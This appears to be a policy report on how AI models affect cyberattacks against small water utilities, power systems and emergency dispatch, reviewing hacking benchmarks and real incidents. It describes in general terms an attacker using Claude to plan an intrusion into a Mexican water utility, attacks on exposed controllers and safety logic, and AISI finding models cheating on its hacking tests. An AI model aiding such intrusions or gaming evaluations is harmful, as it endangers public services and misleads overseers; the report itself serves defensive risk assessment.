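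Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, so its score in April was what the trend would have reached around November. The estimate is rough, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Epoch AI thought the two models had looked alike because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

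It was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organizations had also begun spending far more on finding flaws, helped by Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data over the internet, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

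Epoch AI concluded that the advantage in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both help a state team with few analysts, because people have to check what a model reports.

Anthropic's July results support the finding about exploits. In one test, Anthropic gave models a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to build a working exploit. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences.

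| Model | Working exploits in 250 attempts | At least partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 68.8% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 87.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 90.0% |

These figures also show how much the safeguards on Anthropic's public models reduce the help attackers can get, as long as the safeguards work. Anthropic ran the tests with safeguards off. When they are on, a member of the public who asks Fable 5.2 for help with an exploit will usually get an answer from Opus 4.8, which succeeded about a tenth as often as Mythos 5.

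Another of Anthropic's tests suggests a larger gain in finding flaws than Epoch AI could confirm. In it, models searched fully patched open-source software with no hints about where to look. Opus 4.8 found at least a crash caused by a memory error in 38.5 percent of the targets, and Mythos 5 did so in 80 percent. Epoch AI had called this perhaps the closest thing to a proper test of finding flaws, although it also measures exploitation. Anthropic designed the test and keeps it private, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

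None of this work measures attacks on pumps or relays. Most of the software in these tests runs in browsers, web services and ordinary operating systems. Epoch AI left Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower out of its index because AISI had not published an average score. The results are therefore most relevant to the computers around the control equipment, such as a remote-access gateway. An intruder with a better exploit for the gateway could reach the controllers, and may not need another exploit once there.

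### The newest models

Scores on general hacking tests have risen quickly since the summer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI puts a model at that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

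The security firm Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware. Nobody had planted flaws in these systems, so the model often had to discover its own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the share solved at each level of difficulty:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

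Astra solved 86 challenges in all, compared with 34 for the older model. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a phone. The phone flaw is the most interesting for utilities, because the model worked out how the phone's software behaved by analyzing the compiled program. Controller makers rarely release their source code, and this result suggests that keeping it secret may protect controllers less than before. None of the examples Irregular published involves an industrial controller.

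Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's rating sounds more alarming but is compatible with this finding, because a model could break into many well-protected systems and still fail against the best-protected ones. The distinction hardly matters for most small utilities, because their defenses are far below either standard.

Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry an attack through many stages and recover from its mistakes. The simulated networks have monitoring that responds to the attack and employees who vary in how careful they are about security. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time, against 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. The two companies' models faced different tasks, so the scores cannot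 be compared across companies.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, to 9 November. Anthropic's comparison table for these models gives no separate score for control equipment. No results from tests on industrial systems appear to be public for them or for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. General scores have risen so far that it would be surprising if none of these models could match what Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower in the spring, but this can't be assumed, because Mythos 5 did poorly on that test.

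One reason for the gap may be that AISI no longer gets to test every model before release. Kelly (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic did not give AISI the model before release, although similar American organizations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The American organizations may have run industrial tests, but utilities cannot plan around unpublished results.

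Attackers may also be able to use models without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and remove its restrictions. In July, AISI found that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap applied to the abilities Mythos Preview had in April, open models would have reached them between August and November. AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open models would match the recent jump. Its joint assessment with CAISI the same month found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still trailed the leading American ones.

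### What a test range leaves out

AISI's ranges have no defenders, so a model loses nothing by taking an action that would set off an alarm. In a large power company, analysts might disconnect the intruder long before the last step. Irregular's results suggest that the absence of defenders matters. Astra solved every simulated network attack in Irregular's tests, but it succeeded in only 52 percent of attempts at tasks that involved avoiding detection, about the same as the 51 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

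Researchers have begun to test AI attackers against active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a set-up in which one AI agent attacks a network while another defends it. The attacker is given little more than the address of its entry point and has to discover the rest. AISI also plans ranges with active monitoring and people or programs that respond to an attack.

For the imaginary town, though, a range without defenders is quite realistic, because the town has no analysts and state monitoring rarely covers its controllers. The outdated software and reused passwords in AISI's ranges are also common in small utilities. Results from these ranges may therefore be useful for judging the risk to a small waterworks, even if they reveal little about the risk to a large power company.

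The local equipment is harder to imitate. A contractor may have written the town's control program years ago, left half the values unnamed, and connected a second pump in a way no drawing shows. AISI's builders make sure a path to the goal exists. A real plant may have no such path, or it may have a much shorter one, such as a controller on the open internet that still has its factory password.

A test on a cyber range also ends when the model reaches its goal, while the harm at a real plant depends on what people and equipment do next. If an intruder stops the pumps, the operator may be able to start them by hand before the tower runs dry. A float switch can stop a tank from overflowing whatever the PLC commands, and a small chemical tank limits how much chlorine can enter the water before it needs refilling. With these safeguards, an attacker who took complete control of the system might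 cause a few hours of costly disruption without making anyone ill. The power grid depends more on automatic relays for protection, which would be much weaker if an intruder could also change the relay settings.

The tests may also understate what an attacker could do with these models. AISI expects that models would do better with more than 100 million tokens, and an attacker could help the model whenever it got stuck. But AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reaches a goal through a mistake in the test has not shown that it could do the same at a plant.

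### Which results would justify warning operators

A small utility can act on only a few warnings a year, so the best reason to send one is that it would change what the operator does. The most useful test result would therefore be a working exploit for a named product that utilities own, such as the cellular modem described earlier. One success in ten attempts would be enough to justify a warning, because attackers can try again and can search the internet for the same device.

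Success on an industrial range justifies a more general warning. Mythos Preview's three completed attacks were a good reason to tell utilities to check the links between their offices and their control equipment, because closing an unnecessary link is inexpensive and would help against any model. AISI published that result in May, before the public release of Fable 5, so a state could have sent the warning in time without private access to test results. The warning could not have named a product to disconnect, because AISI did not identify one in its results.

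Opus 5's partial progress on the same range would not have justified another message, because utilities would have had nothing new to do. The same is true of a higher score on a browser test or in Epoch AI's index. Those results matter more to software makers and state security offices, which can use them to decide how quickly to patch.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model can enter an unfamiliar plant, work out how the treatment process runs, and change it without alerting the operator. Reliable success on several different simulated plants would be the most serious warning, and would give operators good reason to practise manual control and fit physical limits on chemical dosing, even at some cost. PNNL's simulated water plant would be a natural place to run the test, which would fit Cantwell and Rounds's proposal for testing at the national laboratories.

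## What attackers have done to water and power systems

No public evidence shows that AI has helped an attacker cut off a town's water or electricity. Hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine without AI a decade ago. In 2026, other hackers tampered with water controls in at least 12 American states, but it is unclear whether they used AI. The best-documented use of AI against a utility was in Monterrey, Mexico, where a model found a possible route to the control systems but failed to get in.

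News reports are often unclear about how far an attack went. In an intrusion, someone gets into a computer without permission. A disruption interrupts a service or forces staff to run it differently. Physical harm means injured people or damaged equipment.

### Attacks before capable AI models

| Attack | Intrusion | Disruption | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Control systems of three electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | No known injuries; some communications devices ruined |
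| Ukraine, December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | None known |
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, November 2023 | A controller at a pumping station | One pump stopped; staff took over by hand | None known |
| Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | Controls of a water tower | The tower overflowed | None known |
| Littleton, Massachusetts, 2023 | The town utility's network, for more than 300 days | None known | None known |

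Skilled teams caused both Ukrainian blackouts, and US prosecutors later charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service over them. In 2015 the attackers got into office computers through infected email attachments, stole passwords that gave access to the control systems, and months later opened the breakers through the operators' own screens. Engineers restored power by closing the breakers by hand. In 2016 the attackers used software that could itself send commands to the breakers. They also tried to disable protective relays but failed. Had they succeeded, equipment could have been damaged when the power came back.

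The attack on Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, took much less skill. Hackers claiming to belong to CyberAv3ngers shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. The water authority took the system offline and ran it manually, with no known risk to the drinking water, according to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023). The group, which has links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, got in through controllers that were on the open internet with default passwords, according to the federal advisory *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023). Sophos thought the wider campaign was probably opportunistic.

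Two months later, hackers made a water tower overflow in Muleshoe, a small Texas town. The news site techyes, citing CyberScoop, reported that customers did not lose service and described the hackers as Russian and probably linked to the group that had attacked Ukraine's grid. Microsoft also reported that pro-Russian hacktivists had attacked exposed American water equipment in early 2024.

American agencies attribute the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state, which denies involvement. In February 2024 the agencies said the group had kept access to some victims, in sectors including energy and water, for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. To stay hidden, the group mostly uses stolen logins and the administrative tools already on a victim's computers, so its activity resembles that of ordinary staff. At Littleton's electricity and water utility, Dragos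 found that the intruders had collected information on how the local grid was laid out and operated.

None of these attacks needed a capable AI model. The attacks that required no expertise did little harm, while the blackouts took experts months to prepare. AI would therefore make the largest difference if it could do much of that preparation.

### The American water attacks of 2026

On 7 April, EPA (2026) and three other federal agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting control equipment at water and wastewater systems and had disrupted some of them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the same day, so the attacks began before the public could use any model of that class. In June, federal agencies warned that unidentified attackers had altered internet-connected gauges on storage tanks in the energy industry and elsewhere, according to TechInformed.

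In the largest known wave of attacks, utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI from 27 July, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert from 30 July. The exposed controllers were from Rockwell's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 series. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so the operators' screens could no longer connect to them and staff could not log in to undo the change.

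The effects varied from plant to plant. If a controller only reported a tank's level, staff could no longer monitor it remotely, but the pumps could keep working. If the controller ran the pumps, staff could lose control of them too, and the outcome depended largely on whether they could run the plant by hand.

Victims told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into leaky pipes. CISA (2026) reported on 30 July that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. No one had reported contaminated drinking water, according to NJBIZ's *Cyberattack targets 2 NJ municipal water systems*.

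At least one organization also found that the programs stored in its controllers had changed at several sites. This is more worrying than a changed password because operators usually notice a lockout quickly, while a controller with an altered program may run a pump wrongly until someone compares the program with a clean copy. If the utility's only backup also contains the alteration, restoring it brings the problem back.

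Attackers targeted control equipment at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, including the one in Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The FBI and EPA noticed that outside firms had set up similar networks for several victims, and warned that an attacker who got into one could get into others the same way. If a contractor installs the same modem and controller in 20 towns, each town saves money, but they may all have the same weakness.

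The FBI also looked into a data breach at Micro-Comm, a supplier to the water sector. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*, the company said the FBI had described the breach as opportunistic and not aimed specifically at Micro-Comm. The company advised customers to change their passwords as a precaution.

Attackers temporarily limited remote monitoring and control at New Jersey's two affected municipal water systems, but staff quickly switched to manual operation and kept the water running, according to My9NJ's *New Jersey water departments targeted in cyber incidents; systems now secured* (2026).

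By early August the attacks had reached at least a dozen states, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA later counted more than 100 systems targeted in July, the first federal count, and that the attackers most often targeted a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. Fewer than 100 utilities may have been targeted, despite the headline, because one utility can own several systems. The count may also include failed attacks.

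CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That is fair for the country as a whole, since most Americans noticed nothing, but less fair for a town where a pumping station flooded or residents had to boil their water.

### Who was behind the attacks

The FBI and EPA named no culprit in July. ABC News' *2 New Jersey municipal water systems targeted in cyberattacks* (2026) cited sources who said Iran was the prime suspect. But investigators had not publicly linked the latest attacks to Iran when ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* appeared in August. The timing raised suspicion because the United States had recently carried out missile strikes in Iran.

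On 30 November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a more detailed attribution in *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, reported that CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the Aliquippa attack, had carried out the earlier water attacks and had begun a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain.

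The group spent 18 months building and rotating a fleet of more than 65 rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). It had leased some of them by the summer of 2024, more than two years before a government advisory exposed the campaign.

In 2023 the group was known for putting a political message on the controller's screen. It has since learned to copy a controller's program, change or delete parts of it, and falsify the values that operators see. Unit 42, citing CISA, added that the attackers had rewritten safety logic and weakened alarms. They needed no malware of their own and probably connected with the same engineering software that contractors use, so an analyst watching the network could mistake an attack for maintenance.

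Palo Alto Networks sells security products and benefits from concern about attacks like these, but other investigators can check part of its finding. Its researchers worked with the product security team at Siemens, a controller manufacturer, and identified a digital certificate that defenders can use to look for the group's servers. The group began leasing servers too early for its campaign to have started with the AI models of 2026, though it could have used them later.

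### How strong the evidence of AI use is

The strongest evidence that attackers used AI is code or chat logs recovered from them, because other experts can examine what the model produced. A developer's account of misuse is also valuable because the developer can see the conversations, but it chooses what to publish and often cannot see what happened on the victim's systems. Investigators sometimes infer AI use from the style of a script, which is less reliable because people also write tidy code with long comments. An official's statement without supporting evidence is the hardest to check.

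| Evidence, strongest first | Example | What the attackers used AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered files | Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Much of an office intrusion and a failed attempt to reach the controls |
| Developer's account | CyberAv3ngers' use of ChatGPT, made public in 2024 | Research on industrial equipment |
| Investigators' inference | An attack in Poland, December 2025 | Possibly part of a program that destroys data |
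| Official assertion | Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Reconnaissance and practice |

The table omits the July lockouts because the 30 July alerts from the FBI and EPA and from CISA did not mention AI. The idea that AI played a part in the water attacks comes mainly from an advisory published three weeks later.

#### The scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

In August, Axios wrote that one recent attack had targeted American water systems with "an apparent AI-generated exploitation script". The phrase appears to come from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on 19 August. The agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using such scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States.

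The attackers first used internet scanning services to find exposed controllers. If a controller had weak protection, their scripts could read and change its memory and stored program. The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying their targets and practising for later disruption. The agencies listed water and energy among the most targeted sectors, but reported no disruption from this activity.

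Several details make it hard to connect these scripts to the July lockouts:

- The FBI had seen the July lockouts only on Rockwell controllers, while the August advisory concerned Siemens models.
- The July attackers locked operators out, while those in August seemed to be preparing for something later.
- The agencies did not say who was behind the scripts, and did not mention the July attacks.

A connection is still possible despite the difference in brands, because a separate July warning about Iranian hackers had also covered one Siemens series. TechCentral.ie wrote that it was not immediately clear whether the same groups were responsible. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not respond before publication.

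Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) described the link more loosely, saying the scripts targeted a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. That is true of programmable controllers in general, but it does not show that anyone used an AI-written script to lock operators out in Minnesota or New Jersey.

The agencies did not publish the scripts or explain how they knew that AI had written them, perhaps because the NSA is protecting an intelligence source. Their statement deserves more weight than most official assertions because five agencies signed the advisory, but outsiders cannot check it. Starks reported that Representative Gottheimer, while promoting his bill, said AI had "accelerated" the threat. That may be true, but it is not evidence about any particular attack.

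If the agencies are right, AI saved the attackers work but didn't give them a new way to break in. The scripts relied on published information, known flaws and a free software library that already handles communication with Siemens controllers. A control engineer could probably have written something similar without AI. Brian Proctor, who runs the control-system security firm Frenos, told Greig that people who could not have written such a script themselves could now use AI to turn a published flaw into working code more quickly.

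#### The intrusion in Monterrey

The evidence from Monterrey is much better because the security firm Gambit recovered the attacker's own files. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organizations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos to help investigate that breach, and Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

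Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and improved the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line central program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Another program, which the attacker used to control compromised computers, went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days.

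In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the control systems and identified it as a promising target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in control equipment. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and ran an automated login attempt. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

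The attacker made a serious intrusion and stole data, but caused no known disruption to the water supply and no physical harm. The outcome could have been worse if the server had still had its factory password. In this case, the basic measures described earlier worked against an AI-assisted attacker.

Dragos concluded that AI let the attackers write tools in hours that would normally have taken days or weeks. That comparison relies on experts' judgement of how long the work normally takes, because nobody ran the same intrusion without AI. Dragos also wrote that it had not seen attackers use AI to breach and disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that current models provide no new abilities specific to control systems. These findings are more credible because Dragos sells protection for those systems and would have more to gain from reporting the opposite.

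The intrusion took place before Anthropic announced Mythos, so advance notice of that model could not have helped the utility. If either developer had noticed the misuse in time, a report during the attack might have helped.

#### Other evidence

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers had asked ChatGPT for default passwords for industrial devices and for help with scripts. OpenAI concluded that the answers gave the group only limited help, which the group could also have got from public tools without AI. Since the group has tried AI for this kind of work before, it would not be surprising if it had used a better model in 2026, but the 2024 report cannot show that it did.

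The evidence of AI use is more tentative in the Polish case. On 29 December 2025, attackers broke into more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat and power. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, reported a month later that the attackers had damaged control devices and cut the farms' communications with the grid operator, but had not interrupted the supply of electricity or heat. The investigators suspected that a language model had helped write one of the data-destroying programs. But the attackers had used that program against a manufacturing company, so it is not evidence that they used AI against the power sites.

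### The shutdown of a British power plant

A British power plant shut down for four days in the summer of 2026 after Iran-backed hackers broke in, according to a report in The Telegraph that Axios summarized. The shutdown came around the time the American water attacks began and did not affect Britain's wider electricity supply.

Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Axios that he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. Unit 42's later finding that CyberAv3ngers had targeted British energy organizations fits this view but does not prove it. Details including the type of plant and the devices the hackers had reached were still unknown in August.

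It is also unclear whether the hackers stopped the plant themselves or the operators shut it down as a precaution. Only a shutdown by the hackers would show that they could control the equipment. Neither account includes evidence of AI use.

### Why the record is incomplete

Attacks on small utilities are easy to miss. If a controller at the imaginary town's water tower stops responding, the operator may blame a faulty modem and ask the contractor to replace it. CISA warned in July that some cellular modems were undocumented and missing from routine security scans. Even a utility that recognizes an attack may not report it. An FBI and EPA alert asked victims to report attacks but did not require them to.

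Intruders who want to stay hidden are even harder to count, because a record based on outages would leave them out. Volt Typhoon spent most of a year in Littleton's network without stopping any pumps or breakers, and the attackers with the Siemens scripts also seemed to be preparing to act later.

Attacks can also be overcounted. *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* notes that CyberAv3ngers falsely claimed to have broken into several critical infrastructure organizations in Israel. Hackers who want publicity have a reason to exaggerate, and so may a utility that would rather blame a foreign government than its own maintenance. On balance, though, the recorded number of attacks is probably too low, because quiet intrusions don't attract the attention that false claims do.

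AI use is even harder to detect. A controller receives the same command whether a person or a model wrote the script that sent it, so the victim's records will rarely show which it was. The details from Monterrey are public only because researchers recovered the attacker's files. The model's developer may have a record of the conversations, but not if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer. The misuse reports that Ahern wants could therefore reveal some AI use, but they would miss attackers who use such models.

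People can also see AI where there is none, since a headline about AI gets more attention than one about a default password. There is no evidence that the July attackers used AI, but that doesn't settle whether they did.

### Number, speed and severity

Known attacks on American water systems have increased since 2023. AI may have contributed, but the July wave has simpler explanations. The United States and Iran were in conflict, many controllers were still connected to the open internet, and the attackers had spent 18 months preparing.

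There is better evidence that AI has made attackers faster. In Monterrey, Claude identified the link to the control systems within hours of the break-in, and the five federal agencies wrote that AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed to write scripts against controllers. Mueller told Axios that attackers once had to buy a device or study its manuals before they could attack it. Experts in the same article said AI was not fundamentally changing how hackers break in. The time saved is probably greatest for attackers who know little about industrial equipment, but one well-documented intrusion is not enough to show how much faster attacks have become in general.

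AI has not made attacks measurably more severe. The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 affected far more people than any known attack involving AI. The water attacks of 2026 did more damage than the Aliquippa attack, but Unit 42 found methods typical of people with ordinary engineering software and time to learn it.

Most worryingly, attackers have begun to alter safety logic and alarms, which is most dangerous at plants with few mechanical backups.

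## What attacks have done to emergency services and local government

Attacks on ordinary computers have disabled American emergency services' vehicle terminals, dispatch rooms and public alert systems for days or weeks. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, 911 calls still got through because staff switched to backup systems or moved to a neighbouring centre. No public evidence appears to link AI to these outages, though in 2025 a criminal used AI to extort a group of organizations that included emergency services.

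### From the call to the crew

Sending a crew to a 911 call depends on several computer systems. One of them, the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software, tracks every open emergency and every available crew.

| Step | Computers involved | What staff can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| The call reaches a centre | Call routing, location lookup | Send calls to another centre and ask callers where they are |
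| The call taker records the emergency | CAD | Write it on paper |
| The dispatcher sends a crew | CAD, radio system | Track crews on a whiteboard and use voice radio |
| The crew reads the details on the way | Terminal in the vehicle | Ask the dispatcher by radio |
| Police check a person or address | Records system | Telephone another agency, or go without |

Each fallback is slower or provides less information. A dispatcher can easily track two ambulances on paper, but not forty on the night of a storm.

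Ransomware can force a centre onto these fallbacks even if it never reaches CAD, because the city may have to shut down its whole network to stop the malware from spreading.

Some sudden outages are technical faults rather than attacks. Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026) describes one in Oakland, California, in October 2026, when a dispatch centre's CAD system froze and the centre also lost its internet connection and all its phone lines. Planners can still learn from it, because a centre whose phones and CAD fail together needs a second building as well as paper forms.

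### Ransomware in cities and states

On Friday 25 July 2025, security software in Saint Paul, Minnesota, flagged suspicious activity on a backup server at the city's water utility. The city hired a response firm the next day and cut off most remote access on Sunday. On Monday the attackers tried to encrypt the city's servers, and the city shut down its network.

The City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025) says that staff answered 911 calls without interruption and that police, fire and ambulance crews kept responding. But its timeline shows that the terminals in police cars did not meet the security requirements for reconnecting to computer-aided dispatch (CAD) until 5 August, and that the city expected to finish the fire department's terminals a day later. Crews therefore probably had less information than usual for about a week, although the city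 had tested a backup connection on 1 August.

The recovery took far longer than the emergency. The National Guard sent 34 people for 17 days, and more than 3,000 employees reset their passwords in person. St. Paul refused to pay a ransom and rebuilt its systems from clean backups. By 22 October, nearly three months after the attack, the city had restored 75 percent of its systems, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026) puts the cost of the immediate response at $2.5 million, excluding stronger defences. The governor authorized $1.2 million in state disaster aid, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack*.

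Saint Paul had many of the basic protections that security specialists recommend, including a second login step for remote access, monitoring software and offline backups. These gave the city time to respond and a way to recover without paying, though they did not keep the attackers out. Three days before the city detected the intruders, CISA had published a warning about Interlock, the ransomware group that later claimed the attack. Officials have not said how the attackers got in, so it is unclear whether an earlier warning would have stopped them.

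Early on 7 August 2026, malware infected the network of Suisun City, a Californian city of about 30,000, affecting 911 call routing and police and fire dispatch (Coker, 2026, *Suisan City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident*). Headlines about disrupted 911 service overstated the disruption. Mayor Alma Hernandez told the public broadcaster KQED that the 911 system had never gone offline, because the city transferred its calls to the Solano County dispatch centre and sent its own dispatchers to work there.

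They were still there in September, according to Suisun City's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026). The city resumed regular operations more than a month after the attack (Jones, 2026, *Suisun City returns to regular operations weeks after disruptive malware attack*). The mayor still expected the network to need several more months, according to CBS News' *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident*. Officials had not confirmed in August that the malware was ransomware, but the council met to consider demands from whoever was behind it.

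Nevada's state government did not discover a 2025 ransomware attack until August, although an employee had mistakenly downloaded the malicious software as early as May. Residents could not get driver's licences, employers could not run background checks on new hires, and the state put workers on paid leave. Full recovery took nearly a month and cost at least $1.5 million, which insurance covered, according to AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. The services AP lists are administrative, so the case is better evidence of the cost of ransomware than of danger to life.

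Keeping emergency systems on a separate network can limit the damage from an attack. In August 2026, ransomware led Fort Scott, Kansas, to shut down City Hall and its core network, but the city's public safety and industrial control systems stayed isolated from the attack (Topping, 2026, *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack*). The city had restored its other systems by 23 August. An October incident in Nebraska closed county offices and disrupted city and county phones, but 911 kept working (Topping, 2026, *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones*).

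No measured response times appear to be public for any of these cases, so the claim that nobody waited longer for help depends on the word of officials, who have a reason to reassure residents during a crisis.

### When many places share one supplier

A town can follow every security rule and still lose a service because its supplier was attacked. This happened in November 2025 to cities and counties that use CodeRED to warn residents about severe weather and evacuations. The ransomware group INC claimed it entered the supplier's systems on 1 November and encrypted files on 10 November, after ransom talks failed. Local governments in 15 states issued notices to residents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*.

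Some of them then lost a second way to warn people. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's national system, IPAWS, carries official warnings to mobile phones, radio and television. The City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) told residents that IPAWS was disconnecting authorities that used CodeRED to send alerts. This was a sensible precaution, because an intruder with a stolen login might have sent false warnings, but it came when these authorities most needed another channel. In Minnesota, Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) directed residents to other sources, including the county's website and Facebook pages. Unlike a phone alert, which can wake someone at night, these reach only people who think to check them.

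A cyberattack on the CodeRED emergency alert system left cities and counties around St. Louis unable to use it to send tornado warnings to residents' phones (Dissent, 2025, *Cyberattack disables Onsolve Code Red emergency alert system across St. Louis region*). The National Weather Service issues its own tornado warnings, so residents still had some protection, but local officials would have had no such backup for ordering an evacuation after a chemical spill.

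The harm depended partly on whether a county had other ways to send alerts. Sonoma County (2025), in California, also used the CodeRED alert service but said it had been able to send alerts throughout. The supplier rebuilt the service from a backup made on 31 March, so some accounts were missing. A resident who had signed up in June might have expected a warning and not received it.

Vermont had a similar problem a year later. Nearly all its police agencies, and many fire and ambulance services, use a dispatch and records system called Valcour. Late on 16 November 2026, its maker, CrossWind Technologies, told the state about a possible security incident, and the state took the system offline. Dispatchers in Windham County switched to paper, radio and telephone, according to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026). State officials said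 911 calls and emergency responses were unaffected. Three days later, they had not said whether anyone had broken into the system.

The system was still down in early December. Brattleboro's police chief, Jeremy Evans, said the outage "doesn't slow the response time" but leaves officers knowing less about each call, which can put them in more danger. The state was considering going back to the software that Valcour had replaced, and hoped to have a temporary system by the end of the year and train staff on it in January (Solsaa 2026, *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*).

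Shared suppliers can also make defence easier. A single message from CrossWind let Vermont act for nearly every police department in the state by the next morning, which would have been impossible if each had bought its own software. If a test found that a new AI model could break into a widely used dispatch product, warning the supplier would therefore be at least as important as warning the state.

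### How AI could change these attacks

Darby told Congress in May that AI-enabled attacks on state and local governments were growing rapidly, and that attackers could now move between systems in minutes or seconds. She gave no examples. The strength of the evidence varies across the four uses of AI that would matter most to a call centre.

| Use of AI | Evidence so far | Would a hacking test measure it? |
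|---|---|---|
| More convincing deceptive messages | Observed in crime generally; tested on volunteers | No |
| Faster ransomware and extortion | Observed in at least one campaign; tested on simulated networks | Largely |
| False emergency calls in AI-made voices | Observed with computer-generated voices | No |
| Floods of automated calls | Observed without AI; predicted with it | No |

Criminals already use language models to write emails that trick people into opening a file or giving up a password. In a 2024 experiment led by Fredrik Heiding of Harvard, 54 percent of recipients clicked a link in emails that AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts. Checking for bad spelling, as staff in a small city may have learned to do, would now give little protection. But Nevada's attackers needed only one employee's mistake, and people made such mistakes long before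 AI.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to break into and extort at least 17 organizations, including emergency services, health care providers and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data instead of encrypting it, so the attack may not have interrupted emergency dispatch. Anthropic did not name the victims, so this is hard to check.

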